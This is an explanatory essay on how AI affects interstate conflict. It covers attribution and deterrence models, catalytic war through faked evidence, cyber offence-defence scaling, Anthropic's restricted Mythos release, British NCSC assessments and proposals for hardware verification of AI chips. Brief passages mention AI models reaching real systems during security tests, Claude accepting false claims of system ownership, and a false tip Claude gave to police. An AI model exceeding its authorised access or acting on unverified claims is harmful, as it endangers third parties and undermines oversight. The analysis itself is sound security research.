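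Investigators who suspect a state of a cyberattack may have the wrong state, or its government may not have ordered the attack. In the early 2000s, experts suspected the Chinese government of carrying out Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American networks. But Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the attackers could also have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country that had altered its digital traces.

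### Deterring several suspects at once

Uncertain attribution weakens deterrence because an attacker who may escape blame has less to fear. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) identifies another effect, which appears only when there are several possible attackers.

In their model, one potential attacker at a time may get an opportunity to attack, and takes it if the benefit outweighs the added risk of punishment. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one. The evidence can mislead the defender in three ways:

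- It can miss an attack. Iranian officials at first blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.
- It can raise a false alarm. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported a suspected Russian attack on its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers whom its Michigan branch had hired.
- It can point to the wrong attacker. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the United States discovered intrusions into its military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators blamed Iraq, and the US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

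If we ignore false alarms, the defender's suspicion of attacker *i* is

suspicion of *i* = (pᵢ × sᵢ) / (sum of p × s for all suspects)

where p is how likely a suspect is to attack when it can, and s is how often its attacks would leave this evidence. Suppose states A, B and C are equally aggressive and the evidence fits all three equally well. Each is 33 percent suspect. If A becomes twice as aggressive, suspicion of A rises to 50 percent, while suspicion of B and C falls to 25 percent each. The defender is now less likely to punish B or C after any given attack, so they attack more often too.

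This effect has a limit because suspicion depends on how aggressive each attacker is compared with the others. If all three doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always settles at a single level of aggression for each attacker.

Some states make their attacks look like the work of a more notorious state. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In an extension of the model, attackers are most likely to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Wolitzky told MIT News that a government whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. A government that can commit in advance to how it will retaliate should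 threaten the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

Better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose the defender retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked, and the usual evidence makes it 80 percent sure, so it always retaliates. A new forensic test makes it certain in half the cases but lowers its confidence to 60 percent in the rest. The defender now retaliates in only half the cases, and a guilty attacker escapes punishment about 38 percent of the time. The defender also stops punishing innocent states, so it may still prefer the new test.

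The model is less useful for understanding escalation. It implies that a defender always gains from having a more destructive way to retaliate. But it ends after one round of retaliation, whereas a real state punished for someone else's attack can hit back. The basic model also assumes that attackers do not care whether anyone else faces retaliation, so it leaves out those who attack to get a rival punished.

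### How a third party could start a war

A catalytic conflict is one that a third party provokes between two states, deliberately or not. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none did. The political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital deception is becoming more accessible to such third parties than acquiring a nuclear weapon.

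Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes several fictional crises. In one, two nuclear states are already in a tense confrontation when a third party spreads fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. Suppose the launchers belong to state A, and its rival is state B. The crisis could stop at several points:

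1. The fake images spread online. Independent analysts or software may expose them before officials take them seriously.
2. B's intelligence agencies pick up the story. Their own satellites may show the launchers still at their bases.
3. B's leaders ask A for an explanation. A may convince them through a hotline or a private channel, though a government preparing an attack would also deny it, so A may have to show evidence.
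4. B puts its forces on alert, and A responds in kind. Either side may stand some forces down visibly. This step is especially dangerous because A's launchers may now really be moving, which seems to confirm the fake images.
5. B's leaders consider a pre-emptive strike. They can afford to wait if they trust enough of their own weapons to survive.
6. B strikes. The two governments may still discover the deception and limit the war, but people have already died.

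If each of the first five steps had a 50 percent chance of failing to stop the crisis, about 3 percent of such deceptions would lead to a strike. Across 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one strike would be about 47 percent. The true odds could be higher, because leaders in a severe crisis have little time and expect the worst of each other, which weakens every check at once. They could also be lower, because leaders who have seen through one fake are more likely to doubt the next.

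Something similar has happened without AI. In November 2008, while militants were attacking the Indian city of Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, which is the fourth step described above. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then contacted the real minister, who denied making the call. Pakistani officials at first insisted that the call was genuine. Voice cloning would make such a call more convincing today. But the episode also shows that outsiders can calm a crisis, so having more states with good intelligence could help as well as harm.

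In 2016 a fake news story reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and the Israeli defence ministry replied that the story was false. The two countries were not in a crisis, and neither moved any forces.

The Modern War Institute suggests that leaders are less likely to check who is behind a cyberattack during a crisis. This is plausible, but they also have a powerful reason to check before risking a nuclear war. The risk of blaming the wrong attacker may be greater when the response looks limited. A third party could sabotage an AI data centre and leave the United States and China suspecting each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), both governments would already expect such sabotage.

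### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Having more armed states could also make each one more careful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He reasoned that war between nuclear states could destroy either side's cities, so even an aggressive leader has little to gain from starting one. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reports that Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make weak states especially cautious, and thought Iraq would be more careful with the bomb than without it.

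Waltz assumed that nuclear weapons would spread slowly. He counted only seven nuclear states after 35 years, including India and Israel. A slow spread gives new owners time to learn how to protect their weapons and gives rivals time to adjust.

Scott Sagan, who studies how organisations handle dangerous technology, expects more nuclear states to make the world less safe. He and Kenneth Waltz debated the question in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz assumed that leaders would behave sensibly, but Sagan pointed out that military organisations look after the weapons, and that these organisations' routines, secrecy and narrow interests can lead to accidents or miscalculation even if the leader wants peace. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

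That remark captures the danger of a nuclear accident, but it leaves out the wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented. Both sides can also cite the same evidence. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and the two countries fought a war near Kargil. Waltz could point out that the war stayed limited, and Sagan could answer that Pakistan's generals started it despite the nuclear danger.

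### Whether their arguments apply to AI

Kenneth Waltz's argument that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons promotes stability applies poorly to AI. Nuclear weapons deter without being fired, and a leader who orders a nuclear strike expects catastrophic retaliation. States use AI against each other every day, mostly for spying or persuasion, and seldom suffer much when caught. AI also spreads much faster than nuclear weapons did, because people can download many models and hacking tools for free.

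A government cannot count a rival's AI systems the way it counts warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the difficulty of detecting AI and the large role of companies in developing it among the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Someone can copy a model in a few hours, and the copy looks the same whether its owner uses it to write emails or to break into networks. A government therefore cannot tell whether it faces ten capable attackers or a hundred, or judge how strong a threat would deter them.

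AI may reverse Waltz's point that a weak state with a few nuclear weapons has everything to lose if it uses them. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive than the United States in cyberspace because it has no large technology industry for others to attack. A poor country with few computers can threaten a rich one that depends on them, and would suffer little from retaliation in kind.

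The best case for something like Waltz's view concerns defence. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on attacking ground forces. If AI let small states do the same to invaders, their larger neighbours might become more careful. This effect would depend on visible battlefield losses, so it gives little reason to expect fewer covert attacks.

Sagan's argument applies better to AI. As more organisations use AI, more of them will make mistakes, and constant use gives each of them more chances to do so. But most AI failures so far, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, have been recoverable, so it would take many of them to do as much harm as one nuclear accident. The comparison becomes much closer if an error reaches nuclear forces, or if many militaries depend on one model with a hidden fault.

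### Wars between smaller states

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller conflicts deserve more attention, because great powers can get drawn into them. They cite 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946.

They divide the path from a smaller conflict to a great-power war into steps:

risk = conflicts × share that draw in opposing great powers × share that escalate × (1 − share that diplomacy defuses)

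A slight drop in how often diplomats succeed could by itself double the risk of great-power war. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, 10 percent draw in great powers on opposite sides, 20 percent of those bring the great powers close to fighting, and diplomats defuse 99 percent of the dangerous cases. That gives 0.012 great-power wars a year, or one every 83 years. If diplomats defused only 98 percent, there would be one every 42 years.

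Several current conflicts could follow this path. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, whose ships regularly confront Chinese vessels in the South China Sea. At least six outside states support one side or another in Sudan's civil war. India and Pakistan now have ties to opposing great powers.

The Cold War is evidence against expecting escalation, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues call this a base rate of zero, but that figure depends on how one defines a great power. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones.

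They argue that the superpowers managed a persistently high risk and sometimes only barely succeeded. Their evidence includes 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, and a study of 58 cases, which found that threats to defend an ally failed to deter an adversary 41 percent of the time. But neither figure measures how close a typical proxy war came to a superpower war.

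Their explanation of why the superpowers avoided war is more useful. Leaders usually had hours to decide, could talk to each other and knew each other's nuclear red lines. A patron could also distance itself from what its proxy did. AI could weaken each of these safeguards. For example, an autonomous weapon might mistake a patron's ship for an enemy's, and a forged recording might lead leaders to doubt a genuine message.

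Proxies can also help great powers avoid fighting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous after it invaded openly in 2022. AI could make supporting proxies cheaper and easier to conceal, which might keep a patron's own soldiers out of the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is somewhat likely to make proxy escalation more dangerous, but that the increase may be small. They also warn that several of their paths to war depend on the same spread of AI capability, so adding up the risks may count its effect twice.

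### Whether the competition is an arms race

Smaller wars can also speed up military competition, because armies test new weapons in them and rivals copy what works. By 2024 a Ukrainian system called Avengers was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that four-fifths of the critical electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has agreed to supply up to 12,000 workers for a Russian factory that builds Iranian-designed drones, and is likely to learn from the work.

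Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain that wars like this spread AI capability, but much less sure that this leads to an arms race or makes great-power war more likely. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom they cite, argued in 2021 that "arms race" is the wrong term because AI is a general-purpose technology and because military spending on it fell far short of the abnormal growth that defines an arms race. He saw an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

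Scharre's point about spending is now five years old, and the war in Ukraine has since led several militaries to spend more on autonomous weapons. But higher spending by two rivals would not prove an arms race without evidence that each is responding to the other, because both might be buying the same technology because it is useful. If China halved its military AI budget and the United States carried on as before, their spending would look more like parallel modernisation.

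Whether a competition is labelled an arms race matters less for arms-race stability, because a government can feel pressure to build up its forces without an abnormal rise in spending, particularly if it believes that the first state to adopt a technology will win. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals were especially dangerous. In the model, investment in safety could increase the risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

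Arms races do not always lead to war. A study by Toby Rider and colleagues found that they are most dangerous between established rivals, which is a reason to worry more about military AI in the United States and China than about its worldwide growth. The risk of war also depends on which weapons states buy. If AI mostly helps defenders, as cheap drones have often done in Ukraine, more spending could make an attack less attractive.

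### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

States have attacked each other's networks for decades, and the victims have seldom responded with force. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog collected. One is that conflicts escalate within cyberspace but have not yet spread beyond it.

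Part of the explanation may be that cyberattacks give leaders a way to respond short of war. Healey and Jervis call this a "pressure release valve". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The public may also tolerate cyberattacks more than physical ones. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage.

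The closest thing to an exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Baliga and colleagues say this was apparently the first time a state answered a cyber threat with direct military force. But Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

This record is good evidence that leaders do not treat every intrusion as an act of war, but weaker evidence of what would happen if attacks became much more frequent. If each serious cyberattack had a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a war, 500 attacks would probably pass without one, because the chance of at least one war would be about 22 percent. Over 5,000 attacks, that chance would rise to about 92 percent.

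Attackers have also shown restraint in choosing many of their targets. A government that has spied for years usually has some idea of what its rival will tolerate, and the people running its operations have had time to reconsider each one. A new group with AI agents may lack that experience, and an agent that acts within minutes may leave people no time to reconsider.

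## Defence, limits on access and agreements between states

Governments and companies can reduce the danger from AI-enabled actors by making attacks fail, keeping the most dangerous capabilities from some actors, and giving rivals reasons and means to show restraint.

| Approach | Whom it affects | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Making attacks fail | Every attacker, including unknown ones | Owners fix flaws too slowly, or cannot fix them |
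| Limiting access | Mainly actors who cannot build a strong model themselves | Other developers catch up, and thieves and resellers get around the limits |
| Agreements | Governments that fear escalation | A state cheats, or the attacker never agreed to anything |

Good defences work even if nobody knows who the attacker is, so they become more valuable as attribution gets harder.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

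The offence-defence balance can change when attackers and defenders both invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to have

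usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

| a and d | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has not fixed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both search harder, the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender has already fixed a growing share of them. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, extra effort by both favours the defender.

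Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and at each point only the force above twice the defender's strength gets through. The defender has to spread its forces evenly across the points, while the attacker can concentrate up to one unit at each. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender now has half a unit at every point. France left a gap in its defences before 1940 by not extending the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

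In the flaw model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody adds new flaws. AI could make both assumptions false. Attackers and defenders who use similar models may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But developers use AI to write more code, which can add new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it was unclear which side automated searching would favour in the short run. They expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

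That conclusion is about the number of flaws, but an attacker may need only one. Even if each side independently had a 99 percent chance of finding each of the 100 flaws, the attacker would still have about a 63 percent chance of holding at least one that the defender had missed. Defenders therefore also need to limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

### Slow fixes, old equipment and unequal access

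Real defenders often cannot fix what they find, or lack the attacker's tools. The next table applies the same formula to five illustrative cases.

| Case | Usable flaws |
|---|---|
| Both sides find 90%, and the defender fixes everything it finds | 9 |
| The same, but the defender fixes only a fifth of what it finds in time | 74 |
| Both find 90%, but 20 of the flaws are in old equipment that nobody can update | 25 |
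| Only the attacker has a strong model (a = 0.9, d = 0.1) | 81 |
| Only the defender has a strong model (a = 0.1, d = 0.9) | 1 |

Slow fixes do more damage here than old equipment. Somebody has to write the update, test it and install it on every affected machine, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, finds that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that already have a fix (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as keeping systems running after their makers have stopped supporting them. Horne forecasts that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such systems on a large scale (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks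 on UK Infrastructure*).

Defenders also find it harder to let AI act by itself, as Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, explains in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacking agent gets clear feedback, because a break-in either works or does not, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending agent may get no feedback on whether it prevented anything. It also works on live systems, where a bad update or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants people to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

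Chismon's argument is strongest for actions that are hard to undo. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, the FBI's advice to cut off compromised accounts automatically is reasonable for most office staff, because an administrator can restore an account in minutes. Automatically cutting off the account that controls a power station would be much riskier.

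### What the restricted release of Claude Mythos achieved

An AI developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slowest step.

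Much open-source software depends on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. In May, according to a quotation on longform.social, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and that they had fixed 75, or about 14 percent. This is an early figure, since many of the reports were probably only weeks old. Anthropic planned to report another 827. The maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

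Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger. According to the ledger, developers had fixed 421 flaws. But its main list contained 82 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws, while a separate list of the same entries contained only 70. Many fixes never receive a catalogue number, so the 421 figure could be correct, but outsiders can't confirm it. VulnCheck still considers tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

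In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. If Schneier is right, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale.

OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, attackers whose models are six months behind can automate tasks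 only about 40 percent as long.

### The British assessment

The NCSC's 2026 publications are among the most detailed official assessments of how AI affects cyberattacks. They include an annual review and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. The main judgement, in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), is that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to attack more targets. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent.

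According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on an application open to the internet, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service.

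For 2028, the NCSC also considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. The second forecast is cautious, because groups that investigators link to China and Russia were already relying on AI agents in 2026.

Officials' assessment of current attacks changed during the autumn. When the review came out on November 3, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, including more than 1,000 in one month in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both observations could be correct, because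 attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would previously have attempted by hand.

None of those attacks used a new weakness, and the NCSC believes that basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two AI models solved the hardest test network that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a flaw in the network for the models to find. Attackers with such models could exploit flaws for which no update exists yet, so basic security may become less effective. The NCSC now advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours.

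The annual review concludes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. These views could both be right if defenders need years of investment to realise their advantage, which the NCSC itself warns is "not a given". The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, but Chismon concedes that organisations cannot yet rely on such agents.

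### Restricting models or arming defenders

The best argument for restricting access to a model like Mythos is that some defenders protect everyone else. If the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, millions of customers can install the update without using the model themselves. Giving everyone the model on the first day would let attackers search the same software for flaws before its maker had fixed any.

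This works poorly for systems that only one organisation uses. AI agents have been exploiting weaknesses such as forgotten supplier portals and old passwords, which no outside vendor will fix, so the owner has to look for them. A town's water company may not be on any developer's list of trusted partners, while its attackers can download an open-weight model. The NCSC found that recent attackers mostly relied on cheap open models or illegal resellers, so restrictions on the strongest models would not have stopped them.

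Early results from defenders are encouraging. Government teams have used frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to the NCSC's director of operations (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). Project DROMOS, a British government trial planned to last four weeks, found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical, after officials extended it to live systems.

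Anthropic has also decided to give access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's summary, *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Each new user adds to the risk that someone will steal or resell access, but the risk differs by task. Checking one's own systems for known weaknesses does not require the strongest model, so developers could offer that service widely and let only vetted users search for new flaws and write exploits. Developers would still have to confirm that customers own the systems they are testing, because Claude has accepted false claims about this before.

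Restricted access can also worry rival states. A list of thousands of serious, unfixed software flaws is useful for defence, but an intelligence agency could use it to attack. Chinese officials cannot verify that American agencies have no access to what Anthropic's partners find, and they may respond by collecting flaws of their own. Fixing the flaws quickly and publicly would reduce that suspicion, because it would also protect Chinese users of the same software.

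### Promises about military AI

Rivals can reach agreements because both usually want to avoid a war that neither has chosen. During the Cold War, these agreements were often confidence-building measures, which are generally less formal than arms-control treaties and include sharing information, admitting observers and following common rules during military operations.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cited this in spring 2026 as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and noted that Britain and France have made similar commitments. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are not among the countries Horowitz listed.

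The statement rules out very little. It has no definitions, inspections or penalties, and it does not legally bind later leaders. Both countries could keep to it while using AI to detect missile launches or recommend a response, so a president could still make the final decision based on a false alarm. But officials who oppose an automatic launch system can cite it.

Horowitz thinks insecure nuclear states, which are the most tempted to automate, may be the least willing to promise to keep humans in control. Safer retaliatory forces might therefore do more to preserve human control than a better-worded promise.

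The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more countries and a wider range of weapons. The United States launched it in February 2023, and Horowitz counts sixty endorsers. Under it, states should test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These steps are directly relevant to failures like the one at Minab, where staff reportedly expected software to warn them about old records.

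The declaration is not legally binding either, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by early 2025. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision dropped that passage. Support for such declarations may be weakening. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final statement, and the United States and China did not.

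### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement gave the two navies rules and a channel for discussing dangerous encounters, and Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would encourage militaries to tell each other about autonomous systems they deploy and to report accidents quickly. It was still a proposal in spring 2026.

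Such reports would be most useful when a victim can't tell an accident from an attack. If two navies' underwater drones collided, a prompt explanation through an established channel could stop either side from preparing to retaliate. But a navy can't observe how autonomous another navy's drone is, so it would have to take part of the explanation on trust. A state could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, when governments have more time and less reason to lie.

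Governments may hesitate to share much, because a detailed report could reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. During the Cold War, American officials were willing to discuss some of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the locks made an arsenal safer without making it more powerful. Horowitz would like to find an equivalent for AI but says it is unclear how one would work.

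The proposal is also limited to militaries, so it would not have covered any of the cases in the summer of 2026 in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. A better version would require each government to pass on reports from its AI companies and to name an office that foreign governments could call.

### Checking what AI chips are doing

A promise to limit AI development is hard to verify, because data centres look much the same whatever they are computing. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips could provide evidence of compliance. Each chip would have a small guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove certain facts about the chip's work, or block work that broke an agreed rule, so nobody would have to rely on the owner's word. States that rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction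 (MAIM) could use this evidence to check whether a rival is bidding for dominance.

Rivals would first have to trust the processor. A country might suspect that it contains a backdoor, just as people have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design a processor and put both on every chip. The chip would lock itself if their outputs differed. They think this might raise the cost of the security parts from around 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

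Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, their chance of detecting cheating would depend on how many chips had been altered.

| Altered chips | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable check against a secret project that needs thousands of chips, but it is almost useless against theft, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie so propose several other layers of protection, including random allocation of chips to buyers and searches by national intelligence agencies.

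The full system was a proposal in April 2025 and would need an international body to run it, but parts of it could arrive sooner. In December 2025 Nvidia was reported to have built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in. This could help expose smuggling, but it does not reveal what the chip is computing. A state could also train a dangerous model on chips it had bought before the rules began, unless the agreement covered those chips too.

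### Reaching actors who sign nothing

None of these four measures directly binds criminals, militants or lone hackers. The Biden-Xi statement concerns nuclear weapons, which none of them has. The Political Declaration and an incidents agreement would apply to a militia or contractor only if a government controlled it and chose to enforce the rules.

Hardware verification could cover companies that train frontier models, but not small users, because training such a model takes a great many chips and a government could require every large data centre to register. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they think an agreement could exempt consumer graphics cards. Such an agreement would not affect a hacker who runs an open-weight model on a few of these cards.

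States can, however, agree to police the people on their own territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar rule for AI could require states to prosecute people who sell stolen access to models, and to help foreign investigators trace attacks. It would work against criminals whose governments gain nothing from them, but would do little about North Korea's hackers, because they steal for their government.
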